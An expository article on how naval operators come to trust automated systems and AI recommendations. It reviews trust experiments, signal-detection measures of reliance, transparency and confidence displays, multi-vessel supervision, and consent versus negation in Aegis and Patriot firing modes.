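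*Mortal vs. Machine*, a later model for comparing trust in people and robots, omits benevolence because present robots cannot have genuine goodwill. It keeps "value congruence", which is whether the robot balances competing aims as the person would. Officers could test this by checking, for example, how much time a vessel gives up to keep well clear of a fishing boat. A shipmate who makes the same choice may do so out of concern for the people in the boat, and would probably show that concern in situations nobody had tested.

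People answer moral questions about robots when researchers ask them. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle (2019) analyzed answers from 759 people recruited online. Each person read about a robot in one of four jobs, such as choosing airport passengers for body searches, and rated it, then rated it again after learning that its behavior had changed. In some versions, the robot went from completing its task 7 times out of 10 to completing it either 10 times or only 4. In others, it began either to follow every airport procedure or to disregard them.

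Ratings of reliability and capability rose and fell together, as did ratings of sincerity and ethics. The results therefore fit two kinds of trust, one in ability and one in character, better than four. The character ratings also responded less to the changes. The participants only read short descriptions of robots, so they risked nothing by trusting one wrongly.

*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a very small laboratory experiment with a real robot about a foot tall, suggests that moral trust in a robot can change separately from trust in its performance. After the experimenters staged a breach of trust, participants' moral trust in the robot fell, while their trust in its performance did not clearly change. Only 14 people's results were usable, too few to rule out a fall in performance trust as well. A hidden operator was also controlling the robot, so a person was behind the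 behavior that participants judged.

People answering the questionnaire can mark an item "Does Not Fit" instead of scoring it, and they do this more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. Malle and Ullman later added a fifth dimension, benevolence, after asking 92 people to sort trust words into groups and name each group. The second most common name for the group of ethical words was "loyal". Ordinary people apparently class loyalty with moral character, the side of trust for which there is the least evidence about a machine.

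Shipmates also know that others are trusting them, and may behave better because of it. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan that Lee and See describe, people ran a simulated plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, while others thought they were handing it to another operator, although the same controller ran the pump. People who believed that others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to hand control to the supposed operator. This belief made no difference when they knew it was a machine. One possible explanation is that people think they share responsibility with a human partner but remain fully responsible when they use a machine. An officer of the deck who lets software steer is in a similar position to someone who knowingly hands the pump to a machine.

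### How trust falls and recovers

The best-known experiments on how trust changes with experience used a simulated pasteurization plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs. Lee (1992) reports four of them in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. They repeatedly rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

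When a controller developed a fault, trust in it fell most at first and then kept falling over several trials. After a temporary fault ended, trust recovered gradually but not fully. Lee and See suggest this was partly because operators who had switched to manual control could not see that the controller was working again. If the fault was permanent, trust fell until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

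Predictability mattered as much as the size of the fault. In later plant experiments, a small fault with erratic results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. Similarly, sailors can correct more easily for a compass that always reads five degrees high than for one that wanders by two degrees.

An operator's first experiences with a machine also have a lasting effect on trust. Lee and See report that people trust a machine less if it starts out unreliable and improves than if it starts out reliable and gets worse. This is a problem for a navy that sends new vessels to the fleet early so that commanders can learn how to use them, because much of the commanders' experience will be with the vessels at their least reliable.

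A simple model shows how slow gains and sudden losses combine. Trust, T, runs from 0 to 1. After each success, T moves a tenth of the way toward 1, so it becomes T + 0.1 × (1 − T). After each failure, T falls by 40 percent, to 0.6 × T. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Event | T |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 |
| After 1 success | 0.55 |
| After 5 successes | 0.70 |
| After 10 successes | 0.83 |
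| After 1 failure | 0.50 |
| After 10 more successes | 0.82 |

One failure wipes out the trust gained from ten successes. Each success adds less as trust grows, from 0.05 for the first to about 0.02 for the tenth. A failure lowers trust most when trust is high, for example from 0.99 to 0.59.

The model overstates how easily trust recovers, because it assumes that the operator sees every success. If the operator takes over by hand whenever T is below 0.6, then T stays at 0.50 after the failure, however well the machine would now perform, because the operator never uses it. Whether this happens depends on the kind of machine. A watchstander who has stopped using a program that ranks threats can still glance at its rankings and see whether they are right, but an officer who has taken over a vessel by remote control learns nothing about how it would have steered.

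The model also treats all failures alike and puts the whole loss into one step, whereas Lee's operators lost trust over several trials.

Operators' self-confidence also affects whether they use automation. Lee's operators tended to use the controllers rather than manual control when their trust in the controllers exceeded their confidence in themselves. Trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias for or against automation together accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how they used the controllers. That is an impressive fit for a psychological model, although some of it comes from the biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes toward automation. Hoff and Bashir call these attitudes disposition.

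Self-confidence can be misplaced. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behavior and performed exactly as well as they did. In another, drivers who knew the city lost more trust in a car's navigation aid when it made mistakes than drivers who didn't. An officer of the deck with years of experience in a particular strait might similarly lose more trust in an uncrewed vessel that makes an odd turn there. But experience can also make people more willing to rely on a machine. When researchers compared pilots with students, the pilots handed more tasks to automation, apparently because they were used to it.

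It is less clear whether one machine's failure damages trust in others. In the pasteurization plant, a fault in one controller did not lower trust in the rest. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, found something different when 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labeled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time, while the other three were always right. Without being told how accurate the drones were, these students trusted all four about equally. When Shaw's team gave them the accuracy figures and feedback on their answers, they trusted the faulty drone less than the rest, but their decisions improved little.

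The difference may be because the controllers in the plant did different jobs, while the drones looked and behaved alike. A squadron of Corsairs is more like the drones. Sailors who see one lookout fall asleep don't usually conclude that the next lookout will too. But if one boat fails, it makes more sense to distrust the identical ones, since an error in one boat's software is probably in all of them.

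### Trust outside the laboratory

Konaev and colleagues found few American military research programs that directly study trust in human-machine teams. Most of the wider research also concerns automation with fixed functions rather than autonomous systems. Studies of people at work are therefore few, and some are small, but they cover things that experiments with a simulated dairy cannot.

Balfe and colleagues watched experienced railway signalers in four British control centers, each for 90 minutes, and asked them about their trust in a program that sets routes for trains. The program had been used for decades on parts of the network. Signalers rarely switched it off, but often stepped in to force or prevent a particular decision. In this respect, the job was closer to a bridge watch than most experiments are, since experiments usually make people choose between fully automatic and fully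 manual control.

In Muir and Moray's plant experiments, operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. For the railway signalers, the strongest factor was understanding what the program was doing and why. Railways would not keep using an unreliable signaling program, so reliability may have varied too little to explain differences in trust. The program did not show which route it would choose next, so signalers had to predict its choices from experience. Under similar conditions, some intervened far more than others, and groups that intervened more or less also differed on some measures of trust. The observations cannot show whether differences in trust caused the differences in intervention, because a signaler who often steps in also has fewer chances to see the program choose correctly.

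Pilots have to trust some systems to take control from them. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system flies a fighter away from the terrain if it predicts a crash and the pilot has not reacted. In a study mentioned by Balfe and colleagues, test pilots' trust in a prototype collision-avoidance system depended on its false alarm rate, performance and transparency (how much a machine shows of its aims, reasons and expected results), and on their familiarity with the maneuver it flew. False alarms plausibly matter a great deal, since a needless escape maneuver could spoil an attack or a landing. The study did not test how much the pilots' trust affected their actions.

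Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, looked more closely at when pilots take over. They studied about 200 hours of tests, from 2021 to 2023, of a two-seat aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot aboard. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit video and flight data and estimated their trust at each moment on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated a threshold, the amount of trust the situation required. In this scheme, a pilot takes over when the threshold rises above their trust.

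In the riskier parts of a flight, the threshold of trust the pilot needed to leave the automation on changed more than the pilot's trust did. During takeoff, the pilot kept a hand over the switch that disengages the automation. In cruise, the system flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot, and the pilot's trust slowly grew. The threshold was highest during landing. By the same reasoning, a captain might leave an uncrewed vessel alone on the open ocean but take control near a harbor without having lost any trust in it.

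Some of the takeovers had little to do with safety. During taxiing, when the risk was low, pilots sometimes took over because they found the system's acceleration and braking too gentle. In tests that required the aircraft to pitch and roll in sharp, repeated swings, pilots were willing to accept bigger swings if they were flying, even though they knew the system had finer control. Some pilots took over out of impatience, so a takeover was not always a sign of distrust.

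These results come from only five people, who rated the pilots' trust long after the flights. The raters relied partly on body language and on when the pilot had disengaged the system, so the close match between estimated trust and behavior partly results from how they made the ratings. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

A U.S. Naval Institute article, published after a drone first refueled a Navy fighter in 2021, describes how naval aviators come to trust people and aircraft. They trust other pilots, even strangers, partly because anyone who wears the "Wings of Gold", the badge of a qualified naval aviator, has completed a long and well-documented training program. Their trust in an aircraft comes from flying it and from checks before each flight. The plane captain, the sailor who looks after the aircraft on deck, signs off on those checks, so trusting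 the aircraft also means trusting that sailor.

The article recommends treating autonomous aircraft much the same way. The software would have to qualify for each kind of aircraft and mission, as pilots do, and a robotics specialist would sign off on it before flight. Aviators would begin flying with the machines in training. The system would also have to be able to tell pilots about its faults and conditions that might stress its judgment.

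This is a proposal by people who know naval aviation, and nobody had yet tested whether it would produce trust. Qualifying software also differs from qualifying a pilot, whose skills change slowly after the test. An update can change the behavior of every drone in the fleet overnight. The article calls for specialists to review each new version, which would help with safety, but the aviators' months of experience would still be with the old version.

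For *Trust in Automation* (2019), Field held interviews and focus groups with 20 members of the British armed forces, nine of them submariners, and with seven civilians. Many had a different worry, that automation reduced their independence, especially when it took over work from human teammates. This feeling was most noticeable among the submariners, but they also spoke more clearly and confidently about such things than the others did, so they may simply have been better at expressing a common view.

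The participants disagreed about how military service affects trust. Some thought that military training prepares people to trust whatever equipment their commanders give them. Others thought that bad experiences and the lack of independence in a strict hierarchy made trust harder. There were too few participants to show how common either view is in the Royal Navy.

Field's participants also mistrusted technology more when it blurred the line between people and machines. A navigation device that speaks its directions, for example, blurs that line more than one that only shows a map. British planners at the time hoped to give command systems humanlike avatars, partly to help operators work with them. If Field's participants are typical, a submarine's crew could find it harder to trust a machine that behaves like a shipmate than one that is plainly equipment.

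## How trust is matched to a machine's reliability

A crew can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also mention paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call relying on automation more than is warranted misuse, and rejecting automation that would have helped disuse.

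### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how reliable it is in a given situation. Lee and See draw this as a graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which tends to cause misuse, and points below it represent undertrust, which tends to cause disuse.

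Trust can be right on average and still be wrong about every machine. Suppose a captain has three uncrewed vessels that give way correctly in 70, 90 and 99 percent of encounters, and expects them to do so in 84, 86 and 88 percent. These expectations are almost exactly right on average, but the captain trusts the worst vessel far too much and the best one too little. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has poor resolution, because large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. The students in Shaw's experiment likewise trusted one faulty drone about as much as three perfect ones.

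Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a machine or a particular moment. A captain whose trust has high functional specificity might rely on a vessel to hold its route but not to detect small wooden boats. If the captain's trust also has high temporal specificity, it will drop when fog comes in and recover when the fog lifts. The Royal Majesty's crew seem to have lacked temporal specificity, since they kept trusting a system after it had stopped working.

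Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, define trust calibration as a decision made separately for each recommendation. Even if a program was right in 99 percent of its tests, a watchstander cannot tell from that figure whether it is wrong about the contact now on the screen. If the contact is unlike anything in the tests, the figure does not apply to it.

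### Telling good advice from bad

The easiest way to study calibration is to count how often people follow a machine's advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers use these counts to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. The counts also can't distinguish an operator who checks all the advice and finds it correct from one who follows it without checking.

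Signal detection theory offers a better measure. Psychologists use it to study yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint echo is a submarine. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyze how people take advice.

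We can model each recommendation as leaving the operator with an impression of how sound it is. Good advice usually makes a better impression than bad advice, but not always, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for good advice and one for bad. The operator accepts any recommendation that makes a better impression than some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, and it measures how well the operator can tell good advice from bad. Bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centers, and it measures how readily the operator accepts advice in general.

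Both can be calculated from H, the share of good advice the operator accepts, and F, the share of bad advice the operator accepts.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The operator leans toward agreeing when c is negative and toward refusing when c is positive. The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide.

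Suppose an operator must choose between two uncrewed vessels on each of 200 missions, and a program recommends one each time. The program is right on 150 missions and wrong on 50. An operator who always agrees therefore makes 150 correct choices without using any judgment. The table compares this operator with two others.

| Operator | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct choices | Times the operator agreed | d′ | c |
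|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 150 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 150 | 200 | 0 | not defined |
| Leans toward agreeing | 135 of 150 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 155 | 165 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Neutral | 120 of 150 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 160 | 130 | 1.7 | 0 |

For the operator who leans toward agreeing, H is 0.9 and F is 0.6, so d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, about 1.0. For the neutral operator, H is 0.8 and F is 0.2, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, about 1.7. The formulas can't be used for the operator who always agrees, because z(1) is infinite, but someone who accepts everything is not telling good advice from bad. Experimenters avoid this problem by slightly adjusting rates of 0 and 100 percent.

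The neutral operator agrees with the program least often but makes the most correct choices. A navy that ranked these three operators by how often they followed the program would place the least accurate first and the most accurate last.

Leaning toward agreement can be reasonable, however, because this program is right three times out of four, and an operator in doubt should usually go along with it. With the same d′, the neutral operator would make about 169 correct choices by moving the cut-off to the best place, a c of about −0.65. The operator who already leans toward agreeing could reach only about 156 by moving the cut-off, so to improve much they would have to get better at spotting bad advice.

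Along with making those extra correct choices, the formerly neutral operator would accept about 21 bad recommendations, up from 10. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on why people overlook things in plain view, describes the cut-off as something people can adjust to suit the consequences. If accepting bad advice did three times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the best c would be 0. Sending the wrong vessel to search an area wastes fuel, but misidentifying an airliner could kill everyone aboard, so the same watchstander should have different cut-offs for the two jobs.

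### What happens when a machine shows its reasoning

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have used these measures in a series of experiments on transparency. They designed the displays in consultation with the Australian defense department.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students complete 200 missions each. On each mission, the student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, boats or ground vehicles). The better choice depended on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The weight of each factor varied between missions, and hazards such as rain on a vehicle's route could change its scores on them.

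A program called the Recommender advised one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it had either missed a hazard or miscalculated a hazard's effect. On half the missions, students saw only how the program weighted the three factors. On the other half, they also saw graphs of its calculations, with a symbol for each hazard it had considered and the amount it had added or subtracted. The results below are for the 64 students who received no information about the program's confidence.

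| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

(The values of d′ and c are averages over individual students, so they differ a little from what the formulas would give for the average rates.)

Transparency made the students better at telling good advice from bad (d′) by a small to medium amount, 0.39 standard deviations for those who received no confidence information and 0.32 for those who did. Across all 131 students, transparency accounted for 34 percent of the relevant variation in how much good advice they accepted, 16 percent for d′ and 18 percent for response bias (c). Psychologists usually consider anything above 14 percent a large effect. With transparency, the students also decided faster and reported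 a lower workload and slightly more trust.

These rates work out to about 82 correct choices per 100 missions with low transparency and 87 with high transparency. Always agreeing with the program would have given 75. But in 20 practice missions without the program, the same students had chosen correctly 84 percent of the time, so at low transparency the program mainly saved them a couple of seconds. The comparison is rough because they were still learning during practice.

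The gain in accuracy came almost entirely from accepting more good advice. Students rejected about the same share of bad advice with either display, even though the fuller one contained everything they needed to find the mistake. To find it, they had to compare the graph with the map and notice, for example, that a storm on a vehicle's route had no symbol on the graph. A missing symbol is easy to overlook, and the rest of the graph still showed a complete calculation, with green borders around the supposedly better scores. This made a wrong recommendation look better supported than one given without reasons, unless the student checked it.

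Automation bias is the use of a machine's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for information. It explains how transparency can increase agreement with wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a more transparent display rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling it from good advice.

Their own results were milder. The students' c, which depends on how often they accepted both good and bad advice, became more negative only because they accepted more good advice. The shift brought them closer to the cut-off that gives the most correct choices, a c of roughly −0.5 for students with their d′ using a program that is right three times out of four. It would still be worrying in a task where accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice. The students also leaned toward agreeing with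 the program even though they rated their trust in it at only about 2.3 to 2.6 out of 5.

### Good advisers, poor advisers and optional explanations

The effect of transparency also depends on how reliable the machine is. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose vehicles for missions with advice from a program called the Recommender, which was reliable on either 65 or 90 percent of missions. Participants also had to judge whether the program's information was accurate, so they could not get full marks just by happening to accept good advice. One display showed the program's final scores for each vehicle, and the other also showed how it had calculated them.

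With the plainer display, people used good advice from the weaker program much less than good advice from the stronger one, a difference of 1.06 standard deviations. The difference disappeared with the fuller display, apparently because seeing the calculations let people recognize when the weaker program was right.

People who used the fuller display rejected 76 percent of the weaker program's bad advice but only 65 percent of the stronger program's. A natural explanation is that people check a program less when it is nearly always right. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it makes the rare mistake more likely to go unnoticed. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the other result, because the stronger program gave each person at most 12 recommendations based on inaccurate information, and a broader statistical test found no clear effect of reliability on how well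 people rejected bad advice.

People used the program's advice better with the fuller display, but their reported trust in the program did not change. Only the program's reliability affected reported trust, which averaged 3.1 out of 5 for the stronger program and 2.3 for the weaker one. A navy that surveys its operators' trust after installing a new display could therefore miss an improvement in how well they use a program's advice.

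People might pay more attention to explanations they have asked for than to ones that are always on the screen. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments with 73 and 88 students, using a program that was right 80 percent of the time. In some missions, students could choose whether to see the fuller display. They chose it 41 percent of the time on average, although it carried no penalty and loaded instantly, and 33 of the 161 students never chose it.

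Being able to choose the display did not make participants' decisions more accurate. In the first experiment, students chose the fuller display more often when a mission looked difficult, but higher stakes made almost no difference (40 percent against 37). The stakes were only the size of a cash bonus, and an earlier experiment with a similar task and bonus found that people checked more when more was at stake. Even so, designers shouldn't assume that a watchstander will open an explanation when the consequences are serious.

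The 2025 experiments also showed no clear overall benefit from having the fuller display all the time. In the second experiment, it raised d′ by 0.60 standard deviations for students who received it in the last of three blocks of missions, but it did not help those who received it in the first block. People seem to need practice before they can use the extra information. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues combined six experiments from the series, transparency improved d′ overall and made decisions faster. It did not help people reject bad advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the advice they were given.

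### When the machine reports its confidence

A program could also show people when its advice is more likely to be wrong. In the 2024 experiment, the other 67 students saw each recommendation labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had explained that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent confidence, and the labels were accurate.

This group did no better than the group without labels, and the labels didn't make the fuller display more useful either, even though the students clearly noticed them.

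| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Bad advice rejected | 64% | 74% |
| d′ | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| c | −0.53 | −0.23 |

The labels changed how readily students accepted the program's advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so the extra caution on some roughly cancelled out the extra readiness to agree on the others. When the program was highly confident, students chose correctly on about 88 percent of missions, slightly less than the 90 percent they would have achieved by accepting all its advice. Checking was far more worthwhile when the program was only somewhat confident, as students chose correctly on about 82 percent of missions, compared with 60 percent if they had accepted everything.

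Confidence information worked better in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, described by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which a program advised pilots about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who could see the program's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the program was right only 25 percent of the time when its confidence was low, so rejecting all of its low-confidence advice was a good strategy. Some pilots did this, even though it meant also rejecting the advice when it was right. The labels in the Australian experiment were less extreme, and there is no such simple rule for using a program that is right 60 percent of the time.

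A real program's confidence may also be wrong. Cancro and colleagues distinguish confidence, a program's estimate that its answer is correct, from uncertainty, which includes how far the present case differs from those it learned from. They argue that people should disregard high confidence if the case is unfamiliar to the program. An enemy has reason to create unfamiliar cases, for instance by disguising a missile boat as a type of fishing vessel absent from the training data. A weapons aid that displayed only its confidence could then make a watchstander less careful about a disguised attacker.

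### Judging before seeing the advice

The Australian students leaned toward agreeing, but Berger and colleagues found that people were too reluctant to agree with an AI. Their ten datasets covered more than 41,000 decisions, most of them about medical images, online reviews and misinformation. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. When people initially disagreed with the AI and it was right, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time.

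The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Berger and colleagues counted only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, while the Australian figures include every mission, many of which the student would have assigned to the recommended vehicle anyway. People who have already settled on an answer may also be reluctant to give it up. Explanations did not reliably help Berger and colleagues' participants. Across 16 conditions in which the AI gave reasons, d′ did not consistently improve and c did not consistently change.

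They therefore suggest that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, so that nobody has to judge the AI's advice. If the two disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. In their calculations, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

A warship has more than one watchstander, so it could use this method to classify a distant contact or plan a search. The method would be much harder to use against a missile that will arrive in under a minute. It is also weakest when the AI is wrong. In those cases it did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 percent of the time. Cases that are hard for machines tend to be hard for people too, so a good decoy might fool both the program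 and the second watchstander.

### Supervising several vessels

In all of these experiments, people received one recommendation at a time and had nothing else to do. An operator in charge of several uncrewed vessels has to judge how far to trust each one and keep updating those judgments, and may not have time to do so.

In Gegoff's experiment, a correct decision took an average of 18.0 seconds with the plainer display and 13.5 seconds with the fuller one. Suppose, for illustration, that each vessel sends its operator one recommendation per minute. The operator would spend 54 seconds of every minute handling three vessels with the plainer display or four with the fuller one. Better transparency would let the operator supervise one more vessel, but either display would leave only six seconds per minute for other work.

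With a fifth vessel, the operator would need 67.5 seconds per minute to check every recommendation, and could check only about four in five. If they accepted the rest unchecked, an operator who rejects 73 percent of the bad advice they check would reject only about 58 percent of all bad advice, even though they judged the advice they checked as well as before. Real traffic would make the problem worse because recommendations would arrive unevenly, and two vessels entering the same busy strait would need attention at once.

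Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, extra tasks or time pressure made people worse at using advice, and transparency did not make up for this.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and the people who control or supervise them remotely. Some supervisors decide when to take over, while others stand by until the system alerts them. Unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, which fits Frizell and Weir's warning about operators who suddenly have to take over.

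Zhang and colleagues propose displays that make checking quicker, for example by showing which collision rule a ship is following and how close it will pass to other ships. They also suggest that the system estimate how busy or tired the operator is and adjust how much it explains. This could prevent overload, but if the system leaves out its reasons whenever the operator is busy, it will leave them out in emergencies, when a mistake is most likely to matter.

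### Learning how a machine fails

Another possible remedy is training, such as showing operators the machine making mistakes. The Australian experiments offer some indirect evidence on this. The researchers told participants what kinds of errors the program made and revealed after every mission whether its advice had been right. They also included missions in which the program made a small error but still recommended the right vehicle, so that participants would not learn to reject its advice whenever they spotted an error.

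Even after this preparation, students in the 2024 experiment accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice, so knowing how a machine fails evidently doesn't ensure that people notice when it does. The experiments had no comparison group without this preparation, so they can't show how much it helped. The delayed benefit of the fuller display in 2025 suggests that operators should practice with the display they will use at sea, not only study a list of faults.

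Training could also make operators more suspicious without making them better at telling bad advice from good. Suppose the operator from the earlier example, who accepted 90 percent of good advice and rejected 40 percent of bad, spends a week watching failures and then accepts only 78 percent of good advice and rejects 60 percent of bad. An instructor who tested only with bad advice would see a large improvement. But d′ would still be about 1.0, and the operator would make 147 correct choices out of 200, down from 155 and fewer than someone who always agreed. Instructors therefore need to mix good and bad advice in their tests and score the responses to both.

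### From students to watchstanders

Most participants in the Australian experiments were students with a few hours of experience with the task and only a small bonus at stake. They learned the right answer after every mission, whereas a watchstander who lets a contact pass as harmless may never find out what it was. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies of experts in more realistic settings, including ship navigation and nuclear control rooms, have generally found that transparency improves performance. But those experts were often supervising a system and deciding when to intervene, rather than accepting or rejecting one recommendation at a time.

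A Canadian project comes closer to a naval watch, though so far it has also relied mainly on students. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) had 35 people classify vessels on a simulated surveillance display as friendly, uncertain or suspect. Each 12-minute scenario had 30 vessels, and participants counted each vessel's suspicious features, such as a switched-off tracking transponder. The features changed during the scenario, so participants had to keep checking.

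The researchers plan to add a program called Cognitive Shadow, which learns from people's decisions and estimates how reliable its advice is in a given situation. So far, they have reported only how people perform without it. Participants classified about 81 percent of vessels correctly. They recognized almost all of the friendly vessels but put 25 to 40 percent of the suspect ones, depending on the scenario, in a less threatening category.

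The results with the program will help show whether a machine's estimate of its own reliability can improve d′ as well as move the cut-off. However, the researchers collected these first results partly to train the program. If it learns the participants' tendency to underrate threats, it will make many of the same mistakes, and an operator who also takes a suspect vessel for a harmless one will see no reason to question its advice.

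## Delegated authority aboard warships

The people in these experiments could accept or reject each recommendation before anything happened. A warship's captain can also let a combat system act by itself, including firing missiles. Under long-standing naval doctrine, a commander who delegates authority keeps the responsibility. A court-martial can't try a combat system, so when the system goes wrong, the blame falls on the captain and on the people who designed, tested and maintained it.

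### Consent and negation

A machine that needs consent prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it, while one that works by negation goes ahead unless a person stops it. The two differ most when the person does nothing, perhaps because they are busy or unsure, since the ship then launches a missile only under negation.

The US Navy already uses command by negation among its human officers. The admiral in charge of a carrier strike group gives each part of the fight to a subordinate, who acts without asking first, and the admiral steps in only to change or cancel an order. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers, describes the practice in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. *Fighting Doctrine*, a set of notes from a Navy command course, tells surface ships to take the initiative and inform superiors of the results. According to the notes,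 the guidance used to put more weight on keeping superiors informed along the way. An admiral who hears only the results learns of an action too late to cancel it.

Officers used to this system might find an automatic firing mode familiar, but a combat system in that mode only applies its rules to its sensor data. A human subordinate knows what the admiral is trying to achieve and can question an order that doesn't seem to serve that goal.

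Whether consent or negation is safer depends on the consequences of a slow decision. Suppose a combat system has classified a contact as a threat, and the contact is actually hostile with probability p. The supervising officer identifies the contact in time with probability q, and otherwise does nothing. Let S be the number of people who die if a missile hits the ship, and F the number aboard the aircraft if it is friendly or civilian.

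Expected deaths under consent = p × (1 − q) × S

Expected deaths under negation = (1 − p) × (1 − q) × F

Both lines contain (1 − q), so it cancels out when we compare them. Negation costs fewer lives when

p > F / (F + S)

In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Suppose a ship would lose the same number if it failed to stop an attack. Its defense system can be set to fire unless an officer vetoes it (negation) or only after an officer approves (consent). If the contact might be a harmless two-seat fighter, negation leads to fewer expected deaths when the probability of a real attack is above 2/39, about 5 percent. If it might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, that probability has to be above 290/327, about 89 percent. A captain could therefore reasonably choose negation during a missile attack in an empty stretch of sea and consent under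 a commercial air route. A quicker officer would save lives in both situations but would not change which setting is better.

This calculation assumes that officers who decide in time decide correctly, which did not happen aboard Vincennes or Gettysburg.

Work (2021) writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve or watch every step of an attack.

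### What a captain can switch on

Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, connects a radar to computers and missiles. Crews control its automatic behavior by entering software rules called "doctrine". *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for combat system manuals, describes doctrine as a way to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions.

The real rules are secret, but an invented one shows how they work. A captain might set the system to fire at anything that approaches from the north below 1,000 feet, flies faster than 400 knots and does not answer an electronic challenge. Work explains that a person using a semi-autonomous weapon selects the target before activating the weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. Under the invented rule, the captain exercises judgment when setting the limits, perhaps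 hours before any target appears. The system would therefore fire at a friendly jet returning from the north within those limits if its transponder was broken.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists the modes that public sources describe, alongside those of Patriot, the US Army's land-based air and missile defense system. The table's last column adds what happens if nobody intervenes.

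| Aegis | Patriot | What the machine does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Shows the contact's position, speed and signals | The contact has no identity |
| IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Automatic identification | Challenges contacts and labels them friend, unknown or hostile; on Aegis, can also remove apparent clutter from the display | The label stands |
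| Auto SM | Semiautomatic engagement | Picks out threats and alerts the crew | No missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Fires at threats that meet set limits | A missile leaves |

IFF stands for Identification Friend or Foe, a radio system that sends out a coded challenge which the transponders of friendly aircraft answer automatically.

A ship can require human consent for firing while the software labels contacts by negation, meaning that its labels stand unless an operator overrides them. An officer who approves a shot in Auto SM may therefore be relying on a label that no person has checked. The drop-track doctrine is even harder to supervise, because operators can't easily question the removal of a contact they no longer see.

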